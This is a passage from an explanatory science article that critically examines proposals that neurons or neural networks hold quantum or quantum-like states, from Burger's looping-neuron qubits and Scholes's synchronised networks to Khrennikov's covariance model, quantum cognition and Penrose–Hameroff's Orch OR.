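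Burger accepts that simulated qubits can't become entangled as particles do, but suggests in the 2013 book that interneurons, the cells that connect neurons locally, might imitate certain kinds of entanglement. This is possible because a connection that tells one neuron how a circuit is reading the other can produce any correlation, including values of S above 2. But the inequality assumes that no such message passes, so breaking it this way would show only that the neurons are connected. An experimenter would also struggle to rule out a message between two neurons in the same head, because light crosses ten centimetres in a third of a billionth of a second and a spike lasts about three million times as long.

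## Do neurons in the brain behave as the hypothesis requires?

For a simulated qubit to work in living tissue, a neuron's pulse must repeatedly return and trigger the next one. In 2011 Burger gave the frequencies as 1 to 400 Hz in harmonic steps (whole-number multiples of a common base). The phase must stay steady long enough for another circuit to use it, and the sampling circuit must open for a fixed, very short time. If the loops also store long-term memories, some must keep pulsing for years. Neuroscientists have measured most of these properties in ordinary neurons, though not to test Burger's model.

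### Neurons that connect to themselves

A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes its signal to another. Some neurons also form synapses on themselves, called autapses. Anatomists had seen autapses under the microscope for decades, but nobody could tell whether they worked in pyramidal cells, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, because each cell's own spike hid the current from its autapses.

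Yin, Zheng and colleagues isolated the currents from self-synapses in slices of mouse prefrontal cortex (*Autapses enhance bursting and coincidence detection in neocortical pyramidal cells*, 2018). They attached one electrode to the cell body and another to the axon, the fibre that carries spikes away from it. Then they cut the axon with a laser close to the cell body, so a spike started in the axon could no longer travel straight back. Any synaptic current that still reached the cell body had to come through a self-synapse.

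More than half of the pyramidal cells in layer 5, a deep layer of the cortex, had working self-synapses, compared with 11.5 per cent in the layers nearer the surface. Eight of 28 cells from two men who had surgery for epilepsy also had them. The self-synapses were about five times as strong as the connections between neighbouring pyramidal cells. The signal came back after about 1.9 milliseconds and failed to arrive only 3 per cent of the time.

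The wiring exists and the delay is short enough for loops of hundreds of hertz, which is encouraging for Burger, but the pulse did not keep circulating. Yin and colleagues set off single spikes and trains of spikes, and held six cells close to the voltage at which they fire, yet the firing never outlasted the stimulus. They suggest that the signal returns too soon and fades too quickly to keep the cell firing. The signal also weakens with use, and at 20 spikes a second the eighth response was less than half as large as the first.

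Even without this weakening, the failures would soon stop a loop. If each lap has a 3 per cent chance of failing, half of all loops running at 250 Hz end within 23 laps, or about 90 milliseconds, and only about one in 2,000 lasts a second.

In pyramidal cells, the self-synapses seem to encourage short bursts. Yin and colleagues used an electrode to imitate self-synapses of different strengths while the cells were firing. When the imitated self-synapse was slightly stronger than any they had measured, the initial firing rate rose from about 23 to 66 spikes a second.

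Self-synapses have the opposite effect in basket cells, which inhibit their neighbours and can fire very fast. *Robust perisomatic GABAergic self-innervation inhibits basket cells* reports that a basket cell's synapses on itself inhibit it in mice and humans, and studies in rodents show that this lengthens the gaps between spikes during rapid firing. So the cortical neurons best able to keep up with Burger's frequencies have self-synapses that slow them down.

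In the sea slug *Aplysia*, certain motor neurons involved in feeding excite themselves through slow-acting receptors and keep firing after the trigger has gone. Toutounji (2019), in *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*, simulated a neuron with a self-synapse and found that it either burst more or fired persistently, depending on its settings. The slug's persistent firing comes from a long-lasting change in the cell's voltage, whereas Burger's neuron needs each pulse to return after a set delay, which fixes its frequency.

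### Firing rates and what they cost

*Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* cites a review which concluded that the most common firing rates in the cortex are just below 1 Hz, with a small number of neurons firing much faster. *Multiscale model of primary motor cortex circuits* collects median rates from several experiments in mouse motor cortex, and these range from 0.3 to 7.6 Hz depending on cell type. With Burger's 2-millisecond sampling window, a neuron firing once a second would read as true 0.2 per cent of the time, so most cortical neurons would read as false almost all the time.

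Neurons can fire much faster for short periods. *Spared ulnar nerve injury results in increased layer III–VI excitability* reports that neurons in pig cortex mostly fired fewer than 10 times a second between stimulations, with occasional bursts of up to about 300 times a second. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* (Levenstein and Okun, 2022) describes bursts in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, with spikes about 5 milliseconds apart, or about 200 a second. Each neuron still spends most of its time firing slowly and irregularly.

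One reason is the energy that spikes use. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) estimated that a single spike in human cortex uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel. From the cortex's total energy use, Lennie calculated that its neurons have enough energy to fire an average of 0.16 spikes a second each, or about one every six seconds. Assumptions chosen to make the energy per spike low raised this average only to 0.94 spikes a second.

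A neuron pulsing at 250 Hz would therefore use the spike allowance of about 1,560 average neurons. If the cortex used its whole allowance on such loops, around 12 million of its 19 billion neurons could pulse at once. If each stored image had 100 true attributes and each attribute needed its own looping neuron, as in Burger's memory arrays, the cortex could hold about 120,000 images, with no spikes left for seeing, moving or thinking.

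Later work suggests that spikes use somewhat less energy. *Action Potential Energy Efficiency Varies Among Neuron Types in Vertebrates and Invertebrates* found that mammalian neurons waste much less energy per spike than the squid neurons on which earlier calculations relied. It raised the estimated average firing rate that the energy supply of rat cortex can support from 4 to 6.8 Hz. The same proportional increase would still leave Lennie's human figure below 0.3 Hz.

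In Lennie's calculation, the energy goes into recycling charges and chemicals, because the cell has to pump ions back across its membrane after every spike. Burger expected this recycling to let neurons pulse endlessly with almost no energy. Roughly half the energy use comes from the currents that a spike causes in receiving neurons, and a third from sending the spike along the axon. A looping neuron that somehow kept its pulses away from other neurons could avoid up to about 60 per cent of the energy use, but it would still need energy to send each pulse round the loop.

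Slower loops would use less energy, but they need longer delays. A 1 Hz loop takes one second per cycle, about 500 times the delay that Yin and colleagues measured.

### How long could the phase last?

Suppose that a loop runs at 250 Hz, so that each lap takes 4 milliseconds, with a random error of 0.5 milliseconds either way. Each lap starts whenever the last one ended, so the errors accumulate. If they are independent, some of them cancel, and the typical total after n laps is

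0.5 ms × √n.

After 16 laps, or 64 milliseconds, the typical error is 2 milliseconds, half a period, so the pulse is about as likely to arrive midway between its expected times as on time.

The earlier formula for a qubit, (1 + cos θ)/2, shows what this would mean for a computation. Suppose that some circuit could treat a neuron's phase as the Hadamard operation treats a qubit's, and that a neuron with perfect timing would always give the answer 0. If the errors follow a bell curve, averaging the formula over them gives these chances:

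| Laps | Time | Typical error | Chance of reading 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 ms | 0.5 ms | 87% |
| 4 | 16 ms | 1 ms | 65% |
| 16 | 64 ms | 2 ms | 50% |

By the last row, the neuron is no better as a qubit than a covered coin. Burger's classical qubits avoid decoherence, but ordinary timing noise has the same effect on their phase. If the computation depends on the relative phase of two loops and both drift, their relative error reaches half a period after only 8 laps, or 32 milliseconds.

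The 0.5-millisecond error is a generous assumption. Neuroscientists measure the irregularity of spikes by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between them by the average gap, which in the example gives 0.5/4, or 0.125. In 1993 William Softky and Christof Koch analysed recordings from the visual cortex of awake monkeys, including neurons that fired at up to 300 spikes a second, and found values close to 1, as expected if spikes came at random. At 250 Hz, a value of 1 means an error of 4 milliseconds after one lap, which is a whole period, so the phase would be lost before the next pulse arrived.

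Part of the measured irregularity comes from changes in a neuron's firing rate. In *A doubly stochastic renewal framework for partitioning spiking variability*, Aghamohammadi, Chandrasekaran and Engel (2025) separated these changes from irregularity in the spike timing itself. They found that this irregularity differs between neurons and falls from sensory areas of the cortex to association areas, which combine information from several senses. Their measure is the square of the ratio above, so purely random timing scores 1. They use a score of 0.3 to simulate fairly regular firing. At 250 Hz, that score still gives an error of about 2.2 milliseconds per lap, more than half a period. Matching the 0.5-millisecond example would require a score of about 0.016.

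Burger could reply that these figures describe neurons receiving input from thousands of others. Levenstein and Okun note that an isolated neuron fires regularly when it receives a constant current, so neurons in a well-shielded loop might fire more regularly. But Burger's neurons can't be completely shielded, because they have to respond to triggers and control signals.

Harmonic frequencies would require precise delays as well. Two regular loops at 200 and 201 Hz differ by only 0.025 milliseconds per lap, but if they start together, they are half a cycle apart after half a second. The self-synapse delays that Yin and colleagues measured varied from cell to cell by roughly 0.4 milliseconds. Neurons can synchronize by exchanging signals, but separate loops would each need some way to tune their delay.

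The sampling window has no well-established counterpart in the brain. The nearest is coincidence detection, in which a neuron responds to inputs only if they arrive close together. Yin and colleagues found that how close together they must arrive depends on the type of receptor at the synapse, so it isn't a fixed property of the circuit. They also found that the current at an ordinary synapse between pyramidal cells takes about 5 milliseconds to fall to roughly a third of its peak. At 250 Hz, nearly half of the current from one pulse would remain when the next arrived, so a sampling circuit receiving pulses through such a synapse would have trouble distinguishing a pulse from a gap.

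### Memory and continuous firing

The best evidence that neurons hold information by continuing to fire comes from studies of working memory, the ability to keep something in mind for a few seconds. In 1971 Joaquín Fuster and Garrett Alexander reported that some prefrontal neurons in monkeys kept firing while the animals waited to reach for hidden food. Most explanations of this activity involve groups of neurons that excite one another, so the group can keep firing when one cell briefly stops.

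Albert Compte and colleagues analysed 229 prefrontal neurons in monkeys that had to remember a location. They reported in 2003 that the gaps between spikes were usually more variable while the monkeys were remembering the location than beforehand. This does not look like a pulse going round a loop at a fixed rate.

Some researchers doubt that short-term memory requires continuous firing. In 2008 Gianluigi Mongillo, Omri Barak and Misha Tsodyks proposed that recent activity leaves extra calcium in a neuron's output endings, which strengthens its synapses for about a second. The network could then hold an item with only an occasional burst of spikes to refresh it. Mikael Lundqvist, Earl Miller and colleagues reported in 2016 that prefrontal neurons fired in brief bursts during a memory task, and argued that averaging over many trials had made the firing look continuous. Defenders of persistent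 firing, including Christos Constantinidis, dispute this. The dispute matters little for Burger's hypothesis, because its short-term memory neurons don't need a loop. Neither account requires a single neuron to sustain its own firing.

Long-term memory poses a more serious problem for the looping neuron. Surgeons who repair the aorta, the main artery from the heart, sometimes have to stop the blood flow to the brain. To protect it, they first cool the patient to around 18 to 20 °C, until electrodes on the scalp detect no activity. Some patients suffer strokes or lasting cognitive problems, but those who recover well still have their old memories. If a circulating pulse stored each memory, stopping the pulse would erase the memory, because the silent neuron would hold no other trace of it.

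The weakness of this argument is that scalp electrodes pick up the combined activity of very many neurons, so they could miss a few scattered loops that were still active. But those loops would have to keep running without fresh blood, in cells whose pumps and synapses the cold had slowed.

Besides loops, Burger's 2013 chapter describes a long-term memory element based on long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of a synapse through use, and another that combines potentiation with a circulating pulse. Potentiation is the more plausible store because strengthened synapses can survive a period without firing, but then the brain does not need the loop to keep the memory. In a combined element, the synapses would presumably have to restart the pulse after the operation.

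### Has anyone looked for these neurons?

Burger argued in 2011 that simulated qubits would be active only when called, and that researchers would find it hard to observe them without destroying the local activity. The first point is reasonable for neurons that are usually silent. Levenstein and Okun describe a study of the cortical area that handles whisker touch, in which 14 of 106 neurons fired less than once every 100 seconds. Some such neurons could have a special function that experimenters have not yet triggered.

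However, this defence works only for the loops that Burger uses as switches. Burger's long-term memory neurons would never stop pulsing, so they would be among the easiest neurons in the brain to find. A neuron pulsing steadily at 250 Hz produces 15,000 evenly spaced spikes a minute. The older method of searching for activity by pushing a single electrode through the cortex favoured fast-firing cells.

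The second point has weakened as recording methods have improved. *Membrane potential dynamics of excitatory and inhibitory neurons in mouse barrel cortex* reports recordings from inside 240 neurons in awake mice. Neuropixels probes, thin needles covered in electrodes, record from many neurons at once without entering them. *Associations between in vitro, in vivo and in silico cell classes* describes recordings from 384 contacts, each sampled every 0.033 milliseconds, or about 120 times during one lap of a 250 Hz loop. *Laminar organization of cellular microcircuits modulating human interictal epileptiform discharges* reports the use of the same type of probe in people during awake epilepsy surgery.

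Maps of the brain's wiring could show which neurons to record from. *The unique synaptic circuitry of specialized olfactory glomeruli in Drosophila melanogaster* reports 54 self-synapses in one smell-processing neuron of a fruit fly, or 3 per cent of the neuron's output connections. Three observers identified them independently. The wiring doesn't show whether a pulse circulates, so experimenters would still have to record from such cells.

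Researchers could test this directly by triggering one spike in a neuron with a self-synapse and checking whether it keeps firing at a fixed interval. If it does, cutting the return path should stop it. If the neuron works as Burger's toggle, a second trigger timed to coincide with the circulating pulse should also stop it. Without using new animals, researchers could also search existing Neuropixels recordings for long runs of evenly spaced spikes at one of the predicted frequencies.

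No published experiment seems to have been designed to test Burger's model in this way. In the closest one, Yin and colleagues tried and failed to provoke lasting firing in six cells with self-synapses. Those cells came from slices of prefrontal cortex from young mice, so the result does not rule out looping neurons elsewhere in the brain, or neurons that loop only with chemical signals that the slices lacked.

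## Can synchronised networks of neurons hold quantum-like states?

Burger's neuron loses its phase quickly because nothing corrects its timing errors. A newer version of the idea places the quantum-like state in a whole network of neurons that keep one another in step. Gregory Scholes, a chemist at Princeton University, has worked out which networks could do this. Andrei Khrennikov, a mathematician at Linnaeus University in Sweden, has proposed a way to read such a state from the brain's oscillations. Neither proposal relies on quantum physics in the brain. *The Quantum-Like Brain Operating on Subcognitive and Cognitive Time Scales* (2007) had already argued that the brain functions behind consciousness may follow the mathematics of quantum theory without being physically quantum.

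### One rhythm for a whole network

*Quantum-like states on complex synchronized networks* (Scholes, 2024) starts with 40 nodes, each linked at random to 20 others. A node can be anything that oscillates, such as a neuron or a group of neurons. The network has natural patterns of activity, called modes. A mode gives each node a value such that the sum of its neighbours' values equals its own value multiplied by a factor, which is the same for every node. If all 40 nodes have the value 1, each node's neighbours add up to 20, so the factor is 20. Every other mode has both positive and negative values, so the neighbours' values mostly cancel. In a random network of this size, the factors of these other modes are rarely much above 6.

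The gap between 20 and 6 makes the shared mode robust. When Scholes deleted links at random, the mode stayed separate from the other modes until more than half of the 400 links were removed. Scholes also cites a proof that oscillators linked in this way synchronise whatever their starting phases.

Synchrony would also slow drift. The single 250 Hz neuron was half a period out after about 64 milliseconds. If 80 such nodes keep one another firmly in step and their errors are independent, the errors partly cancel, and the shared rhythm takes about 80 times as long to drift that far, or roughly 5 seconds.

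### A two-state unit

Scholes joins two of these networks with a sparser set of links to make a "quantum-like bit". Suppose each node also links to four nodes in the other half. The factor is then 20 + 4 = 24 when the halves oscillate in step, and 20 − 4 = 16 when they oscillate in opposite directions. Both factors are well above those of the other modes.

The two halves stand for 0 and 1. The in-phase mode has the amplitudes (1, 1)/√2, like the plus state of a qubit, and the out-of-phase mode has (1, −1)/√2, like the minus state. If the links between the halves push them apart, the out-of-phase mode gets the factor of 24 and becomes the dominant one. If there are too few links, the halves lose their synchrony and the unit behaves like the covered coin, while too many links make the weaker of the two modes indistinguishable from the rest.

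In a paper from March 2026, Scholes also allows links that shift the signal by any fraction of a cycle, so the halves can settle at any angle to each other. His formula gives both halves equal weight. A general qubit state can have unequal weights, which would require a further adjustment, such as stronger links in one half than in the other.

Scholes changes a unit's state by reversing the signs of its links, which would be difficult for neurons because a cortical neuron generally either excites all its targets or inhibits them all. The brain would have to switch between separate sets of connections instead. Reading the unit also differs from reading a qubit, because electrodes could record both halves at once without collapsing the state. The probabilities would have to come from some rule for sampling the network, as they do in Burger's model.

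### Combining units, and what it costs

The 2024 paper includes a network version of the Bell states, the four standard states in which two qubits are as entangled as possible. Scholes links two units, A and B, so that their four halves lock into a pattern of phases. The signs of the links determine which of four patterns appears, and each pattern represents one Bell state.

These patterns label entangled states but do not reproduce them. Like Burger's neurons, the network has only two numbers per unit. For two units, that happens to match the four amplitudes of two qubits, but three units have six numbers, too few for the eight amplitudes of three qubits. Scholes acknowledges that more complex states need further work.

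The same paper uses the patterns to imitate superdense coding, a technique in which entanglement lets one qubit carry two bits. In the network version, unit A has two halves, and each can be in or out of step with B, which gives two bits without entanglement.

The 2026 paper combines units differently. Each node of the new network stands for a pair, one node from A and one from B. Two pairs have a link if they share one member and their other members have a link in the original unit. The modes then multiply. If A is in phase and B is out of phase, the combined network has four blocks of nodes with the amplitudes

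(1, −1, 1, −1)/2,

which are the products of A's amplitudes and B's. Scholes proves that classical systems built on this plan can mimic the separable states of any number of qubits, meaning those without entanglement. Suitable systems include waves and networks of oscillators.

The theorem doesn't extend to entangled states. Scholes tried adding links between blocks that the construction leaves unconnected, and measured the result by concurrence, which is 0 for a product state and 1 for a maximally entangled one. For four amplitudes it is

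2 × |w₁₁w₂₂ − w₁₂w₂₁|,

so it tests the same equality that ruled out the "true only for 01" function for separate oscillators. The extra links gave amplitudes of 0.43, 0.56, 0.56 and 0.43, and a concurrence of 0.26. Weakening the original links to a hundredth of their strength raised it to 0.93. Reaching 1 would mean removing the original links altogether, and the network would then fall into two disconnected pieces with no fixed phase between them. Scholes offers these figures only as illustrations and thinks it unlikely that classical systems can produce entanglement.

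Even the separable states require many nodes, because combining units multiplies their node counts. With 80 nodes per unit, six units need 80⁶ nodes, or about 260 billion. At one neuron per node, that is about three times the number of neurons in the brain. Scholes shows that each block can be reduced back to 40 nodes without losing the pattern of links between blocks. Six units have 2⁶ = 64 blocks, so this compact version needs only 2,560 nodes, but the number still doubles with every unit added.

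| Units | Nodes if the units stay separate | Nodes in the compact network | Nodes in the full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 160 | 160 | 6,400 |
| 6 | 480 | 2,560 | 2.6 × 10¹¹ |
| 31 | 2,480 | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | 10⁵⁹ |

At 31 units, the compact network would use every neuron in the brain. Yet the number of nodes in the first column is enough to specify any state the theorem covers, because the amplitudes of a separable state of this kind follow from those of the individual units. The larger network would be worthwhile only if the brain benefited from having a physical block of neurons for every combination, perhaps because it could work on all the combinations at once. Scholes leaves open whether it would benefit.

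### From correlations to a quantum-like state

In *Quantum-like representation of neuronal networks' activity*, Khrennikov and Yamada (2025) start from the brain's oscillations rather than a particular wiring plan. They describe each oscillating circuit by a signal that varies randomly around zero, then calculate the covariance of every pair of circuits, which is the average product of their two signals. A circuit's covariance with itself is its variance, a measure of how strongly it oscillates. The covariances form a square table, or matrix. Dividing this matrix by its trace, the sum of the variances, gives a density matrix, which physicists use to describe quantum systems whose state may be uncertain.

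Take two circuits that each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Writing each matrix row by row, with a semicolon between the rows, the covariance matrix and the density matrix are

C = (1, 0.5; 0.5, 1)

ρ = C/2 = (0.5, 0.25; 0.25, 0.5).

The diagonal entries, 0.5 and 0.5, are the chances of reading 0 and 1. The other two entries measure how much superposition remains. They would be 0.5 for the plus state and 0 for the covered coin, so this state is halfway between them.

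These chances are shares of ordinary signal power, and each circuit supplies half of the total. The Hadamard operation corresponds to replacing the two signals with their sum and difference, each divided by √2. The sum has a variance of 1.5 and the difference has 0.5, so the sum has 1.5/2, or three quarters, of the power. In general, for equally strong circuits with correlation r, the chance of reading 0 after the Hadamard operation is (1 + r)/2.

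| Correlation | Chance of 0, read directly | Chance of 0, read after the Hadamard operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| −1 | 1/2 | 0 |

This gives Khrennikov's model the phase-like feature that a firing rate lacks. But many different networks produce the same density matrix. Two circuits with variances of 4 and a covariance of 2 give the same ρ as the pair above, because the division removes the overall strength. The matrix also omits the pattern over time. Two circuits that are perfectly in step three quarters of the time and exactly opposed the rest of the time have a correlation of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, but so can two circuits that are loosely related all the time.

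A density matrix of this kind also leaves out the wiring, because two circuits that excite each other can have the same correlation as two that only receive input from a third. If Lamme or Tononi is right that experience depends on loops, the matrix omits the property that matters for experience.

Khrennikov, Iriki and Basieva (2025), in *Constructing a bridge between functioning of oscillatory neuronal networks and quantum-like cognition*, suggest measuring a network's cognition by the strength of its correlations. They relate this strength to purity, the sum of the squared entries of ρ, which is 0.625 in the example and 1 for perfectly synchronised circuits. Purity would be problematic as a measure of consciousness, because large numbers of neurons also fire in synchrony during seizures in which people lose consciousness.

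### Binding as entanglement

Lamme attributes binding, the process that joins a tangerine's colour and shape into one object, to loops. Khrennikov and colleagues conjecture instead that the brain represents an object such as a cup as an entangled quantum-like state of two networks, one for shape and one for colour. On their account, the brain starts with the whole image and extracts shape and colour from it.

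Correlation alone doesn't give two networks a joint quantum-like state. If one network has three circuits and the other has four, they produce 3 + 4 = 7 signals, but a quantum description of the pair needs 3 × 4 = 12 combinations. Khrennikov and colleagues report that correlating the two sets of signals cannot generate entangled states unless both interact with a shared background field. They propose that the brain's own rhythms, such as alpha and gamma waves, act as this field. Khrennikov and Yamada propose that new compound circuits form, one for each combination, through synapses or the weak electric fields that neurons produce.

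Whether a state counts as entangled also depends on how one labels the circuits. Khrennikov and Yamada describe two active circuits that oscillate in exact opposition and label them "+−" and "−+". With these labels, the density matrix is that of a Bell state. If one instead labels the same circuits 0 and 1, the matrix is that of a single qubit in the minus state, which has no second subsystem to be entangled with. Khrennikov and Yamada accept that the subsystems are virtual. Twelve circuits can be treated as a 3-by-4 or a 2-by-6 system, and neither division has to match the anatomy.

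It is also unclear why binding would need entanglement. Someone looking at a red cup and a green plate has to keep red with the cup and green with the plate. An ordinary correlation can do this, like the one between two coins glued side by side so that they always show the same face. Entanglement would add something only if the brain also used measurements that disturb each other, and nobody has shown that it does this when binding features.

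### Questions that disturb each other

The best-developed use of quantum mathematics outside physics is in psychology. *Quantum and quantum-like effects across neuroscience* (Wiest and Gupta, 2026) describes about 30 years of work on how people answer questions. Researchers in this field, called quantum cognition, represent a person's state of mind as an arrow and each possible answer as a direction. The probability of an answer is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and that answer's direction, and giving the answer turns the arrow to point that way.

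This makes the order of questions matter. Suppose that someone's arrow points exactly along "yes" to question B, and that "yes" to question A lies 30° away. Asked B first, the person certainly agrees. If A comes first, the chance of agreeing with A is cos² 30° = 3/4. The arrow now points along "yes" to A, so the chance of agreeing with B is 3/4. A "no" to A, which has a chance of 1/4, leaves the arrow at right angles to that, and the chance of agreeing with B is then only 1/4. The total is

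3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 62.5 per cent.

Khrennikov calls the gap between 100 and 62.5 per cent an interference term. It would be zero if answering A only revealed an opinion the person already held.

People's answers depend on the order of the questions, but this doesn't require anything quantum-like in the brain. Tull and Ozawa (2026), in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, prove that a classical model can reproduce essentially any data from questions asked in sequence if answering can change the person's state. Order effects therefore rule out only the simpler classical models in which answering leaves that state unchanged. Khrennikov, Ozawa and colleagues (2024), in *Coupling quantum-like cognition with the neuronal networks within generalized probability theory*, obtain order and interference effects from a network of signalling neurons whose set of possible states is entirely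 classical.

The simple arrow model also predicts that people will change their answers more often than they do. If someone says "yes" to A, answers B and then hears A again, the model gives only a 62.5 per cent chance of another "yes". People tend to repeat their first answer, and Tull and Ozawa point out that no model using standard quantum measurements can reproduce both this tendency and the order effect. Researchers have therefore turned to more general quantum operations, which fit the data but are harder to distinguish from their classical counterparts.

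Naotsugu Tsuchiya, who argued against Lamme in 2010, has extended the approach to experience itself. In 2025 he, Yamada and others proposed the quantum-like qualia hypothesis. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Tsuchiya's group thinks that attending to a quale can change it and that some qualia have no definite value until a person attends to them. A common view instead treats each quale as a point in a space of possible qualities, where similar reds lie close together and attention doesn't move them. The group proposes testing its hypothesis by looking for order effects in people's judgements of what they see, and for violations of Bell's inequality.

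This hypothesis is about the structure of experience, and it could be correct regardless of what neurons do. Tull and Ozawa's result implies that order effects alone wouldn't show that qualia are indefinite, since a classical state that changes under attention would also produce order effects. The hypothesis also takes it as given that people have qualia, so it doesn't explain why a brain has any. Khrennikov and Yamada similarly say that their model does not resolve the hard problem, though they hope that entangled states may help with it.

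### Tests on brains

The closest thing to evidence from the brain comes from computer models. *Quantum‐Like Dynamics in Whole‐Brain Models of the Human Connectome* (Deco, Sanz Perl and colleagues, including Scholes, 2026) compared two simulations of the whole brain. The one described as quantum-like had a larger gap between its leading mode and the rest, like the gap between 20 and 6 in Scholes's network. It fitted brain scans of resting people better and required less energy, as calculated within the model. Models with a larger gap also had a larger interference term.

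An earlier version of the study, *Quantum-like dynamics in the human brain*, concluded that the brain's wiring "promotes QL information processing", where QL means quantum-like. The published version says only that such models may describe resting activity usefully, and sets out what would be needed to show that they explain brain function. The caution is justified, because a large gap shows that a network has a strong collective rhythm, but not that the brain uses the rhythm as a qubit-like state. A resting brain isn't performing any task that would reveal such use.

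Khrennikov and Yamada propose a more direct test. Experimenters would record electrical or magnetic signals from two separate brain areas and multiply each signal from one area by each signal from the other. They would then calculate the covariance matrix of these products, divide it by its trace, and apply a standard measure of entanglement to the result.

As the formula stands, this test cannot find entanglement. At any one moment, the products come from one list of numbers for each area, so they form a product state. Averaging over many moments gives a classical mixture of product states, which is separable by definition. Subtracting the average of each product first would remove this guarantee, but then two areas that merely switched together between two patterns, like the glued coins, could count as entangled. Khrennikov and Yamada's general model, with its new compound circuits, doesn't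 have this problem, but they say that detecting entanglement of that kind is still far out of reach.

They also suggest growing networks of neurons in a dish, stimulating two groups in timed patterns and recording from many sites at once. Drugs such as bicuculline, which blocks inhibition, could make the groups more synchronised. The experiment would at least show whether living neurons can form the required correlations under conditions designed to produce them.

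For Tull and Ozawa, the stricter test is whether pairs of decisions made together violate a Bell inequality. This test needs two measurements on each side that cannot both be made at once, and Khrennikov and Yamada say there is no clear way to identify such measurements in neurons. Two decisions by one person can also influence each other, and so can two neurons, which is an obstacle to a Bell test on either.

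## Which quantum processes inside neurons have been proposed as the source of experience?

The networks of Scholes and Khrennikov imitate quantum states with ordinary oscillations. Penrose and Hameroff's theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), requires real superpositions of proteins inside neurons, which must end in a kind of collapse that standard physics doesn't include. Matthew Fisher's and Hartmut Neven's proposals keep standard quantum theory. Fisher's concerns the spins of atomic nuclei, and Neven's ties experience to the moment when a superposition forms.

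### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

Penrose's argument about the brain began with mathematical logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of mechanical rules for arithmetic can prove every true statement about whole numbers. For any such set, a mathematician can construct a statement G that amounts to "these rules cannot prove G". If the rules proved G, G would be false. So if the rules never prove falsehoods, they can't prove G, and G is true.

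Anyone who follows this reasoning can see that G is true even though the rules can't prove it. Penrose concluded in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that mathematical understanding isn't computation. He argued that if a computer program captured everything mathematicians can establish, they could construct G for that program and see that it was true, so the program would have missed something.

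Most logicians and philosophers who have examined the argument reject it. Hilary Putnam answered an earlier version in 1960. To know that G is true, a mathematician must know that the rules are consistent, and a program that matched a human mind would be too complicated for anyone to check its consistency. The mathematician can show only that G is true *if* the rules are consistent, and the program can prove that too. Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that the argument shows at most that, if our minds are programs, we can't know which ones. Mathematicians also contradict themselves sometimes, and Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent rules.

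Penrose answers that mathematicians correct their mistakes and that the methods they finally agree on are sound. That may be true, but his argument requires them to be certain that all their methods taken together are sound, and it's hard to see how they could be.

If Penrose is right, the brain must do something that no computer can. Ordinary quantum computing wouldn't be enough, because a classical computer can simulate it, however slowly. Penrose therefore looked to the collapse of quantum states, where standard theory gives only the probability of each outcome. He suggested that some unknown law, which no computer could simulate, selects the outcome.

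### Tubulin in two states at once

Hameroff proposed microtubules as the place in the brain where this might happen. They are about 25 nanometres across, give cells their shape and serve as tracks for transport. They are built from the protein tubulin, and each neuron contains about a billion units of it. In the 1980s, Hameroff had suggested that tubulins process information by switching between two states under the influence of their neighbours. In Orch OR, each tubulin can be in a superposition of both states.

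In early versions of the theory, the two states were two shapes of the protein tubulin. Critics calculated that changing shape would take too much energy and give off too much heat, and Hameroff and Penrose agreed in *Consciousness in the universe* (2014). They now place the two states in clouds of electrons in tubulin's ring-shaped parts. The states could be opposite shifts of electric charge in these clouds, or opposite directions of the electrons' spins, which make the electrons act as tiny magnets. Hameroff and Penrose favour spin.

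That preference creates a difficulty for Penrose's collapse, which depends on mass being in two places, because almost all of an atom's mass is in its nucleus. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that shifting an electron by a nanometre would move a nearby carbon nucleus by a few millionths of a nanometre, roughly the diameter of the nucleus. They acknowledge that the effect of electron spin on the position of nuclei is "less clear". If reversing a spin barely moved the nuclei, the superposition would take far longer to collapse.

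### How neurons orchestrate the superposition

"Orchestrated" refers to the role of ordinary brain activity. Signals at a neuron's synapses let in calcium, which activates an enzyme that may mark individual tubulins with chemical tags. This sets the starting conditions for a quantum phase, in which the microtubules are isolated from their surroundings, the superposition spreads and the tubulins compute together. Collapse ends this phase and leaves each tubulin in a definite state, which influences whether the neuron fires and how its synapses change. The cycle repeats about 40 times a second, in step with the gamma rhythm.

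Hameroff and Penrose place these events in the dendrites and cell body, where linking proteins join short microtubules that point in both directions into what they call "local recursive networks". Orch OR therefore also has loops, but they lie inside a single cell and don't carry spikes.

An experience would involve thousands of neurons, so the superposition has to spread from cell to cell. Hameroff and Penrose propose that it does so through gap junctions, channels that directly connect the interiors of neighbouring cells. When these are open, entanglement could spread through a whole group of neurons and unify what the person experiences. In their proposal, synapses still carry information in and out, while gap junctions determine which neurons take part in the same experience. When Hameroff and Penrose wrote, no one had tested whether quantum effects cross gap junctions.

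### When the superposition collapses

According to Einstein's general relativity, mass curves space and time. An object in a superposition of two positions would therefore produce two slightly different curvatures at once. Penrose considers such a state unstable. The physicist Lajos Diósi had earlier proposed a similar scheme, and in both the superposition lasts on average for

t ≈ ħ/E_G.

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. For a rigid object in two positions, E_G is the energy needed to pull apart two copies of the object that start in exactly the same place, against the gravity between them. The time t is an average, like the half-life of a radioactive atom, so any single collapse can come earlier or later.

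Large objects therefore collapse quickly and small ones slowly. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that an isolated electron could stay in a superposition for thousands of years, whereas a cat would collapse almost instantly. To match the 40 cycles a second of the gamma rhythm, they set t at 25 milliseconds:

E_G ≈ (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ J s)/(0.025 s) ≈ 4 × 10⁻³³ J.

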